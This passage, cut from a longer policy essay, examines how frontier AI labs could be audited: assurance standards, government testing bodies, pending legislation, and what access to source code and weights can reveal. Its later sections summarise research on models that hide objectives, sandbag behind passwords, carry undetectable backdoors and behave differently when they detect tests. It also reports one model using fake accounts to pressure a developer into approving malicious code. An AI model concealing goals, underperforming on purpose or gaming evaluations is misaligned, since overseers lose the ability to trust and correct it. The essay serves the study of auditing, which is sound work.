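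The December commitments also put less emphasis on misuse than on unexpected model behavior. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, quotes the White House as saying that the controls should ensure models do not access technical systems "in unexpected ways". This concern fits the summer's incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The accord does mention biological and chemical threats, so an auditor could reasonably ask to examine the classifiers and account checks. But a company might meet all five deadlines before any outsider had tried to bypass those safeguards.

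### What an assurance firm can certify

The signatories could hire a research group such as METR, or a professional assurance firm of the kind that already examines technology companies' controls. In the United States, the best-known product of such firms is the SOC 2 examination, which follows standards from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). The company describes its system and its controls, and an accounting firm examines them against published criteria. The criteria always cover security, and the company can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy.

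A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also takes samples over several months to see whether the controls worked. If the company says departing employees lose their access within a day, the auditor picks some people who have left and checks the records. The auditor then issues a detailed report with an opinion, which companies usually show only to customers and others who agree to keep it confidential.

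ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, covers how a company manages AI. The company must have policies, assign responsibilities, assess the risks and effects of its AI systems, and correct what goes wrong. A certification body can certify the company, normally for three years with yearly checks in between. The standard doesn't set a score that a model must reach on any safety test, so two certified companies could have safeguards of very different strength.

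*Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) describes a newer offering that includes tests of the AI itself. The AICPA and AIUC, the company behind the AIUC-1 standard, jointly offer a SOC 2 examination combined with AIUC-1 certification. Testers run technical tests on AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks, and return every quarter because the risks change. Avani Desai, who runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI assurance, considers the offering promising but says that better methods can't make up for an assessor who lacks expertise or independence.

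For a product like Fable 5, a SOC 2 auditor could check that only certain employees can change a classifier's threshold, that someone approves each change, and that the service keeps the logs it is supposed to keep. These are ordinary controls, but failures in them can be serious. A routine check of settings might catch mistakes like the misconfigured test environments behind Anthropic's incidents. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor could check that the company had assessed the risk of misuse and made someone responsible for managing it.

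Neither would normally show whether the classifier stops a skilled attacker. Technical tests might, if they were hard enough and covered the right product. But it would be hard to keep up with new releases even by testing quarterly, since Fable 5.1 came out less than three months after Fable 5.

Certificates can also mislead people who don't check what they cover. Desai warns that customers may take a favourable report as an endorsement of the whole system even when major risks fall outside the assessment's scope. She thinks reports should state what the assessor examined, left out and found, so that readers can decide how far to trust them.

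### Who counts as an auditor

Desai objects mainly that the accord calls for independent assessments without defining who is qualified to carry them out, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could keep its promise by giving a team of security researchers six months and wide access, but it could also do so by paying the firm that helped design its controls to write a favourable report on a narrow question.

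Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another auditor, argues that a credible market protects auditors who do the work properly from being undercut by those who don't. A careful audit costs more than a superficial one, and if both satisfy the accord, a company has little financial reason to choose the careful one. Both writers work in the audit business and would probably gain from rules that favour established firms, but they are right that the accord leaves open whether a superficial audit is enough.

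Supporters reply that standards usually follow practice. Zuckerberg told reporters after the signing that the accord was "a start". The companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, and the accord says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

There is a good technical reason not to fix the rules too early. According to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), it is still notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend, and there is little agreement about the key risks. A detailed standard written now might require auditors to run tests that later turn out to measure the wrong thing, and companies might learn to pass them. It might also make audits too expensive for smaller developers, which Desai wants to avoid.

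Financial auditing standards did develop out of practice in roughly this way, but it took a major fraud to expose a flaw in the practice. In 1938 investigators discovered that McKesson & Robbins, an American drug company, had reported large stocks of goods that did not exist. Its auditors had not physically inspected the goods, because accepted practice did not require it. The accounting profession made such inspections standard the following year.

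The reply is more convincing about test methods than about independence. Auditors will have to try different ways of testing a classifier before anyone can say which should be compulsory. But nobody needs new research to decide that a firm shouldn't audit controls it designed, or that it should disclose its other business with the client before it starts. Accountants already have rules on both, and the six companies could adopt those rules before they hire an auditor. Practice will produce standards for test methods only if auditors can learn from one another's work, so they will need to see what the first audits covered and how the tests worked, even if the findings stay confidential.

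## The case for audits required or carried out by governments

When outside audits are voluntary, the company that most needs one may be the most likely to refuse. The White House accord, for instance, is not legally binding. Advocates of state action argue that only a government can make every developer open its systems to audit. A legal requirement would also spread the legal risks of being audited across all developers, not just those that volunteer.

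Governments can also handle some secrets better than private auditors. To check whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, testers have to compare its answers with classified information, which few private testers are allowed to see. US law also makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose trade secrets they learn at work.

A private auditor who finds a weak classifier can report it but usually can't make the company fix it. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology says outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", including a duty for companies to fix the problems testers find. A government can impose that duty, fine a company that ignores it, or stop a release.

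Supporters disagree about whether the audits should be done by government staff, by private auditors that companies must hire by law, or by an industry-funded body that a government agency supervises.

### Testing by government staff

The US Commerce Department has had an AI testing centre since the Biden administration, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Companies submit models voluntarily, and the centre used to publish some of its findings. In June 2026, administration officials told it to pause its public reports, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises.

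The centre is also very small. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, says its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. That would pay for only a few of the high-assurance audits Brundage and colleagues describe. The centre hired and fired a director within days in April, the next director resigned after a few months, and in November it still had no permanent head.

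Much of the government's testing policy now comes from an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains that the order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring models' cyber capabilities. These agencies also set the threshold for a "covered frontier model" and design a voluntary framework for reviewing such models. Companies that take part give the government access up to 30 days before release.

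Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reports that the agencies finished the framework, but the White House decided to show it only to participating companies. Outsiders therefore don't know whether the reviewers test a product's safeguards or only the model's capabilities, nor what would count as failing.

It is also unclear how voluntary the arrangement is. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic could not restore them until 1 July. OpenAI then limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the result as a de facto licensing regime. But the withdrawal supports one part of the case for state action, because no private auditor could have taken Fable 5 off the market while Anthropic worked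 on its new classifier against the jailbreak.

Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the government's science and technology department, has more money and a clearer technical role. Its staff test what models can do, try to break their safeguards, and publish some of the results. But the institute is not a regulator and has no legal power to make companies submit their models. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model in September 2026, raising fears in Britain that only Washington would get to review frontier AI. The decision shows how little the institute can do when a company refuses, but it concerned one model and doesn't show that Anthropic had stopped working with the institute.

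The American framework may make such refusals more common. It is expected to govern which "trusted partners" can see a model early, and Axios could not find out whether any foreign government would qualify.

A bill that US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in autumn 2025 would require developers of the largest models to join a testing programme run by the Department of Energy. Biometric Update reports that developers would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request. That is far more than the Commerce Department's centre can demand, but the Energy Department would still need enough specialists to understand the material.

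### What the laws and bills require

Governments can instead write audits, or at least a right of inspection, into law. The main examples differ widely in what they require.

| Law or bill | Companies covered | Outside check | Access | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most capable | The European Commission can evaluate a model when it sees a need | The model, including source code | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
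| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply above $500 million in yearly revenue | No compulsory audit | None for auditors | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Much the same as SB 53 | No compulsory audit | None for auditors | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| FRONTIER Act (bill): annual audit | Frontier developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | A third party checks whether the company followed its own safety framework | Unredacted records, staff and systems, as reasonably necessary | $1 million per violation per day |
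| FRONTIER Act (bill): licensed verifier | Frontier developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | A verifier judges whether the framework and safeguards are adequate | The same, on a continuing basis | $1 million per violation per day |

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model if a company's documents are not enough to judge whether the company complies with the Act, or to investigate risks on a European scale. The office can do the evaluation itself or appoint independent experts. Its request for access must give the legal basis, the reasons and a deadline, and the Commission can fine a company that refuses. If the evaluation reveals a serious risk, the Commission can require the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model.

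These powers are new in practice. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could start fining providers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. The first major amendment to the Act came into force on 27 July. Its changes include later deadlines for high-risk systems and a clarification of the AI Office's enforcement powers (Faegre Drinker, *AI Briefing*, 2026).

Article 92 gives the Commission a power to inspect that it may rarely use, and the Act itself does not require regular outside audits. A voluntary code of practice under the Act does commit the companies that signed it to use independent evaluators in many cases. Article 92 refers to access to the model, and it is less clear how far that extends to the account checks, routing rules and staff procedures around it, although the Commission can demand documents about those separately.

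SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, and the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, mainly require disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks, say how far they used outside assessors, and report serious incidents. California can penalise a company that breaks its own framework, but it has no auditor to check for violations, so it depends on whistleblowers and the company's own reports. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) points out that OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face did not trigger the duty to report because SB 53 defines a critical safety incident so narrowly.

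### How the FRONTIER Act would work

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which a bipartisan group introduced in the US House of Representatives on 23 July, would go much further. Its annual audit would only compare a company's conduct with the company's own framework, so it has the same limit as the accord's promise to check that controls work "as intended". But the largest developers would also need an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough.

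A model is "good enough" if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. Thousands of small frauds that a classifier let through would fall outside this definition. There is no accepted way to weigh faster medical research against a small chance of an engineered pandemic, so two competent verifiers could examine the same evidence and disagree. The department would set minimum requirements for assessments, but each verifier would propose its own methods when it applied for a licence.

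The procedure is more precise than the criterion:

1. The verifier reports at least every six months, and sends the report to the government and the company at the same time. The company can't ask for changes before officials see it.
2. The company has 14 days to say how it will correct any faults.
3. The verifier has another seven days to say whether those corrections are adequate.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company publishes a summary and a redacted copy, explaining the redactions. Federal and some state officials can challenge redactions they think go too far.

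A verifier who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model, even if only the company's own staff use it. Breaking such an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

The bill mentions source code only in the section that would stop states from requiring companies to show it to auditors. Federal auditors would have to argue that they reasonably needed the code. That should be easy for the program that routes suspicious requests but may be harder for training code. The access provisions also don't guarantee computing power for tests. Goyal and colleagues found in experiments that extra computing power or test data can sometimes make up for limited access, so a law that guarantees only information may not give some auditors all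 they need.

The Washington Examiner commentary *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, written about an earlier draft of the bill, argues for using private verifiers rather than simply funding the Commerce Department's centre to run the tests. The tests don't exist yet, and several competing organisations might develop them faster than one small agency. The bill also makes the job attractive by protecting licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits if a model they assessed causes a catastrophe. They could lose their licence for missing the problem, but they would not face the damages claims that help keep accountants careful. Developers would choose their own verifiers, although the department would police conflicts of interest and Congress would get a yearly report on verifiers' independence.

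OpenAI supports the bill. In September LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still showed no action after its referral to two House committees.

One drawback of passing the bill is that it would override state laws. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the sponsors, lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law among the targets. The section that overrides them has no delayed start, but the first federal audits would not be due for at least a year, and verifiers' assessments could take longer because the department must first license a verifier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised an OpenAI proposal on similar grounds, because it explained how to override state laws in far more detail than how to measure risk or who would assess it. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*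 says Congress should override state laws only with a federal law at least as strong as the framework Anthropic proposes.

### An industry body under supervision

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, wants an organisation modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, or FINRA. American brokerage firms pay for FINRA, which writes rules for them, inspects them, and can fine them or expel them from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises FINRA.

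In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Hassabis proposes a similar standards body, funded mostly by AI companies. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. The body would use benchmark scores to decide which models count as frontier models. Companies would at first submit those models for testing voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could sell it in the United States. The body would revise its tests perhaps every quarter and eventually write secret tests of its own.

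This would suit a fast-moving technology better than fixed rules in a statute. But the plan mostly concerns what models can do and has little detail on classifiers, account checks or code inspection. Thirty days is also at the short end of the range Brundage and colleagues give for their most limited audit.

Three days after Hassabis published his essay, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a similar regulator that would report to the SEC. Fortune (2026) explains that the SEC, which has no particular knowledge of AI, keeps coming up because it is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory bodies and oversee them. By September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a standards body of their own.

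Anthropic's Dario Amodei would leave more of the final decision to the government. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June he called for compulsory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, outlines a law that would combine risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, and evaluators based inside the companies. The government could block risky training and releases. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

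Amodei calls this an early outline and says Anthropic has begun to follow parts of it voluntarily. The 60-to-90-day wait would give auditors more time than Hassabis's 30 days. It would also come before a company relied on the model for its own research, when a fault might still be fairly easy to fix.

### Secrecy and political pressure

Many people who want government oversight dislike its current form. In September, 28 organisations, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen, asked President Trump to publish the framework under his executive order. In their letter (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026), they accept that officials may need to withhold some parts for security reasons, but they want to see the standards, requirements and structure. They warn that rules known only to the largest companies put smaller and open-source developers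 at a disadvantage.

The usual reasons for secrecy justify withholding test questions and particular findings, but they hardly justify withholding the list of subjects the government tests. Under the FRONTIER Act, the public would at least get redacted reports, though the government's copies would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests.

Political pressure is harder to deal with. In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials from the Commerce Department's centre would start answering to White House officials. Critics told the Associated Press they feared the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

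The pressure could also go against a company. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the June withdrawal had less to do with safety than with a long feud over Anthropic's limits on military use of its models. This is only a suspicion, and the jailbreak was real, but a process that outsiders cannot examine is unlikely to dispel it.

The usual reply is that legislation would improve on improvised orders. The Institute for Law & AI argues that it is a serious problem for the government to use powers never designed for AI, with no due process for the company, and that Congress should fix this soon. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through an emergency order. A final order would need written reasons and would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. The company could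 ask for a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could later go to court.

That protection is limited for provisional orders, which the Secretary could issue first and which could last up to 45 days. Unless a company claimed that the law was unconstitutional, no court could review a provisional order until a final order followed. Anthropic's models were off the market for less than three weeks in June. Under the bill, a government could take models off the market for that long again and let the order lapse before any judge had looked at the evidence.

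### Whether the industry would capture its regulator

A body that depends on the companies for money and expertise might serve their interests. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and notes that Amodei was calling for restraint while Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company can gain from rules that slow its rivals, even if its concern about safety is sincere.

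Hassabis answers that a testing body needs industry money to hire first-rate specialists and pay for computing power. The Commerce Department centre's $10 million suggests that Congress may not provide that much money. If every frontier developer had to pay a fixed levy, none could punish the body for a bad finding by taking its business elsewhere, as a client can with a private auditor. The levy would not help if the companies controlled the board or wrote the tests, and Hassabis would have them consulted on the first tests. Independent members would therefore need a majority on the board, which his proposal does not guarantee.

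### Trade rules on source code

Some trade agreements restrict governments' power to demand source code. The USMCA, which took effect between the United States, Mexico and Canada in 2020, bars each government from making access to source code a condition of selling software from the other two countries. The digital trade agreement between the United States and Japan has a similar rule. If Canada required every foreign chatbot to pass a code inspection before release, an American developer could object that this violated the USMCA.

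Both agreements, however, let regulators and courts require code for a specific investigation, inspection or examination, as long as they protect it from disclosure. This exception probably covers an inquiry into a particular failure, but it is less likely to cover a yearly audit of every developer. The agreements protect foreign companies, so they would not stop the US government from inspecting the code of OpenAI or Anthropic. The European Union has no trade agreement of this kind with the United States, so Article 92 doesn't conflict with one. The agreements cover source code and the algorithms written in it but don't mention model weights, so a government could argue that it may demand those.

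US support for such rules has varied. In 2023 the US trade representative stopped backing a source-code rule in talks at the World Trade Organization, to leave Congress room to decide how to regulate technology companies. The remaining limits matter most to countries such as Canada and Japan, where people use American models but the government has much less influence than the US government over the companies that make them.

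## What reading the code and the weights can reveal

An auditor with a company's source code can trace a request through the service and see which safeguards apply to it. If the company says that a classifier screens every conversation, the auditor can find where the software calls the classifier, then look for ways a request could reach the model unscreened. A company may offer an app, a programming interface and a version sold through another firm's cloud, and engineers who add a new route may forget to connect the classifier. The auditor can also learn which customers are exempt, which exchanges the service logs, and whether it blocks requests or lets them through when the classifier crashes. To check thresholds and lists of exempt accounts, the auditor also needs the live settings and a history of who changed them.

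Outsiders can do some of this whenever a company publishes code. In July 2026 the programmer Simon Willison (2026) looked through the source code that xAI had released for its Grok coding tool and found remnants of code that used to upload material to Google's cloud storage. He could see that one of the functions now only returned an error. Nobody could have established that by chatting with Grok. But even with an AI system helping him search, Willison wasn't confident that he understood one part of the program. OpenAI's comparable tool has 950,933 lines of code. An auditor can't read all of that closely in a few weeks, and has to pick out the parts that bear on the company's claim.

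An auditor can't tell from the code how a model answers a dangerous question, because the model learned that behavior in training. The same code could train a model to refuse or to comply, depending on the training examples.

### Grok's failure in July 2025

Code can still have a large effect on what a model says. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began posting antisemitic remarks on X and calling itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes xAI's explanation that the problem began with an update to "an upstream code path" at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. Wccftech's *Grok meltdown xAI apologizes after 16 hour rampage echoing extremist posts* adds that the update was active for 16 hours and that xAI called the cause "independent of the underlying language model". The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for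 Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that the update had added an outdated instruction to Grok's system prompt.

xAI's staff then experimented with the instructions to find out which ones were responsible. In the company's explanation, which Willison (2025) reproduced, they blamed three lines. One told Grok not to be afraid to offend "people who are politically correct", another to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the last to reply like a human and keep things engaging. With these lines in place, Grok tended to go along with whatever was already in a thread, including hate speech.

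A reviewer who saw the change on 7 July could have noticed that old instructions were back, but it's less clear that they would have predicted the result. The line about offending people might have worried them, but the advice to match a post's tone looks harmless, and xAI itself had to run experiments to identify which instructions were responsible. An auditor who had tested the same weights with the previous instructions would probably have missed the problem. To catch it in time, someone would have had to notice the change in the code and then test the model with that change in place.

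This account comes from xAI, which had an interest in blaming a few lines of text that it could quickly delete. Auditors could have checked the account by running the model with and without those lines.

They could also have looked at how the change went live. In May 2025 Grok had made false claims about hate crimes against white South Africans in replies on various topics. The news item *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* reports xAI's statement that an employee had bypassed its code review, and its promise of new measures. After the July failure, US lawmakers asked the company which checks it had actually put in place, and whether its tests before either update had given any warning (*Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025)). An auditor could answer the first question by comparing the approved changes with those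 that went live.

### Searching for a hidden objective

Researchers study a model's weights by running the model and examining its internal activity, because nobody can read weights the way a programmer reads code. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, which breaks that activity into thousands of "features", some of which correspond to ideas a person can recognise.

Anthropic planted a serious fault in a model to test whether auditors could find it this way. Developers often train a model to give answers that a second model scores highly. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) taught their model about errors that such scoring models supposedly make, then trained it to exploit some of them. It also exploited others that it had only read about, so it had apparently picked up a general aim of getting high scores. The researchers also trained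 it to conceal this aim.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how the researchers had trained it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data found the hidden objective by using sparse autoencoders, questioning the model and searching the data. The fourth team could only query the model through a programming interface, and did not find the objective.

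That is good evidence for inside access, but the fourth team lacked both the weights and the training data, so the game doesn't show which mattered more. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* partly answers this, because AI agents can replay the game as often as researchers like. A single agent succeeded 13% of the time and tended to fixate on its first idea. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. Tools for examining the model's internals and for searching its training data were both key to winning.

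Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) got a less encouraging result for inside access in *AuditBench*. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as constant flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator had ten guesses to identify each behaviour. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58% without looking inside the model. A helper model wrote many different passages, and the target model continued them outside its usual chat format.

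Tools that examined the models' internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but made little difference or did slight harm on the harder ones. One tool, meant to make the target more honest, often led models to admit to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on false leads. On the hardest models, no tool of any kind improved on plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

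The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. None of the *AuditBench* tools let the investigator search the training data, which had been very useful in the earlier game. The best "outside" tool also needed a kind of control over the model's input that ordinary chat users don't have. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that often failed to use the tools it had, so a better model might learn more from the internals. For now, an auditor who can negotiate only one kind of deep access should probably consider asking for the training data before the weights.

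Auditors have done worse at detecting sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the UK's AI Security Institute, one team prepared five models. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internals. It classified only one model correctly, missing one sandbagger and labelling all three harmless models as sandbaggers.

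The team then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. It found the sandbagger it had missed, but still classified only two of the five models correctly, which is worse than guessing. Training on a single worked example of a test question restored full performance in every sandbagging model. It sometimes improved the harmless models too, so it couldn't reliably show which models had been sandbagging. But an auditor who wants to know whether a model can help make a weapon may not need to know whether it was sandbagging, as long as training brings out its full ability. Taylor and colleagues warn that models with a password may be easier to unlock than ones that underperform for reasons of their own.

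The auditor would need permission to train a copy of the model, which goes beyond the grey-box access in the level 2 audit that Brundage and colleagues propose. Jordan Taylor, who worked on the study, says auditors today can usually find planted goals if the model is aware of having them. But Taylor thinks this may be "easy mode", because more capable models will be better at subverting oversight.

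### How far data and computing power can replace access

A company that refuses to let an auditor inspect its model's internals might still allow more tests. In November 2026 Goyal and colleagues measured how much the extra tests would help. For each of three audit tasks, they trained a small neural network, called a probe, to do the auditor's job. They varied how much of the audited model the probe had access to, how many queries it could make, and the probe's size, their measure of computing power.

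| | Fairness | Manipulation | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question for the probe | How far apart are the model's average predictions for two groups of people? | Did the developer report the model's real response, or its response to a different input? | Is the model's reply a lie? |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four open-weight language models (24 to 72 billion weights) |
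| Access, from least to most | Prediction, raw score, three hidden layers | Prediction, raw score, three hidden layers | Reply text, word probabilities, hidden layers |
| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model |
| Size of probe | 500 to 200,000 weights | 500 to 100,000 weights | About 1,200 to 30,000 weights |

Hidden layers are the intermediate steps of a model's calculation. The researchers ran each combination 64 times, then drew contour lines through the combinations that gave equally good audits. If a contour slopes, an auditor can make up for less of one resource with more of the other. More of a resource makes no difference where the contour runs parallel to that resource's axis.

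Access to more of the model hardly helped the probe estimate fairness, measured as a gap that can be at most 1. It reduced the probe's average error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 as long as the probe was fairly large. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so it can be estimated from the outputs alone.

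The opposite was true of manipulation, where the simulated developer picked a similar input for which the model gave the opposite prediction with about the same confidence, then passed off that response as the real one. Probes were scored by the chance that they rate a manipulated response as more suspicious than an honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe given only predictions scored about 0.5, regardless of its size or how many queries it made. On average, adding the model's raw score raised this by 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05. Queries beyond about 100 per model helped little.

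In lie detection, scored in the same way, most of the benefit of access came from the hidden layer nearest the output. It added 0.13 on average, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. More data partly made up for missing access. On average, a probe given 3,000 transcripts but no access to hidden layers scored 0.90, while one given 100 transcripts and access to one hidden layer scored 0.92. A probe given 3,000 transcripts and one layer scored 0.98. Making the probe 25 times larger never added more than 0.035 when it had all 3,000 transcripts. The models differed, and on Mistral's, more data could make up for the missing layers completely.

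These figures come from lies the model was instructed to tell. On kinds of lie the probe wasn't trained on, its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with the most data and full access. For one kind, in which models changed their answers under pressure from a harmful request, two models' probes did no better than guessing. More data often made performance on new kinds of lie slightly worse, perhaps because the probe fit the details of the old ones too closely.

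Some questions about misuse safeguards resemble the fairness task. If an auditor wants to know how often a classifier blocks a certain kind of request, sending more test requests will probably help more than looking at its weights. If the auditor suspects that the company is supplying answers from a different model, the manipulation task is a better guide, and it suggests that outputs alone may not be enough. But these are only analogies, and the small classifiers in the first two tasks had five inputs each. A better-designed probe might also have done more with the same resources. The researchers didn't test access to weights, training data or source code, so their results don't show how much an auditor gains from reading code.

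### Flaws that no inspection could find

Auditors also face a theoretical limit on what they can discover. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a dishonest builder can hide a backdoor in a model. Someone with a secret key can then slightly alter any input to get the output they want, while the model behaves normally for everyone else.

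They gave two constructions. The first works for any model and uses digital signatures, which let a computer confirm who sent a message. An outsider who could send unlimited questions to both the clean model and the altered one would have no practical way to find even one input on which the models differed, because doing so would require forging a signature. An inspector who could see inside the model might still notice the signature check.

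The second construction withstands that kind of inspection, but the proof covers only certain simple networks that start from randomly chosen numbers. The builder instead chooses those numbers in a way that looks random to anyone without the key. If certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient method can tell a clean network from an altered one noticeably better than guessing, even with the complete network and all its training data.

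If someone could do this to a safety classifier, it could pass every test an auditor devised and still let through any request that carried the key holder's mark. No one has proved that the second construction works for large language models, and most weak safeguards are surely weak for more ordinary reasons. The second construction tampers only with the choice of random numbers, so an auditor could rule it out by supplying those numbers and supervising the training, but could not rule it out if they arrived after training.

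### Models that recognise tests

Testing a running model avoids the difficulty of reading its weights, but the model may recognise the test and behave differently. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. In December 2026, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

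A model may recognise a test and carry on as usual, so the 96% doesn't measure how much the tests mislead. Anthropic tried to get closer to measuring that by examining the model's internal activity. Its automated reviewers found that awareness of a test had shaped one of the model's choices in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). But Anthropic gave little or no indication of how much the choices changed, or whether the changes made the model look better or worse.

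*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measured the effect directly. The experiment gave Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat, then added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The cheating rate fell from 34% to 7% with the added line. For Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a few days and covered a single task, and its author calls it very tentative.

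Hsu and Arnesen (2026) at OpenAI found an effect in the other direction in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. They compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions during long tasks, in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six made the right decision less often in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose shifted its results substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the opposite direction when it was incorrect. An auditor therefore can't assume that a model behaves worse in real use than it did in testing.

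Testers can't always rely on a model's output to show that it has recognized a test, either. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, the UK institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. The model's internal activity may be more informative. In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained simple probes that could distinguish test prompts from real use based on a Llama model's internal activity. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Neo Research also found evaluation awareness in two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

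During a test by a UK institute, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was due to better training or to evaluation awareness, meaning that the models recognised the test. Rereading the transcripts can't settle the disagreement, because the models would behave well in either case.

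Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators therefore need access to a model's internals. One method is to run the model with the internal signal associated with being tested weakened, and see whether its behaviour changes. If it does, the original test was misleading. The method depends on finding the right signal, and weakening that signal may disturb something else. Evaluators can't use this method through an ordinary programming interface.

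In misuse tests, the main model might refuse more often than it does in real use, or hide what it knows about biology. Classifiers are probably less affected. A classifier may do better on artificial test prompts than on real attacks, but testers can reduce the gap by writing more realistic prompts.

### Matching the audited version to the live one

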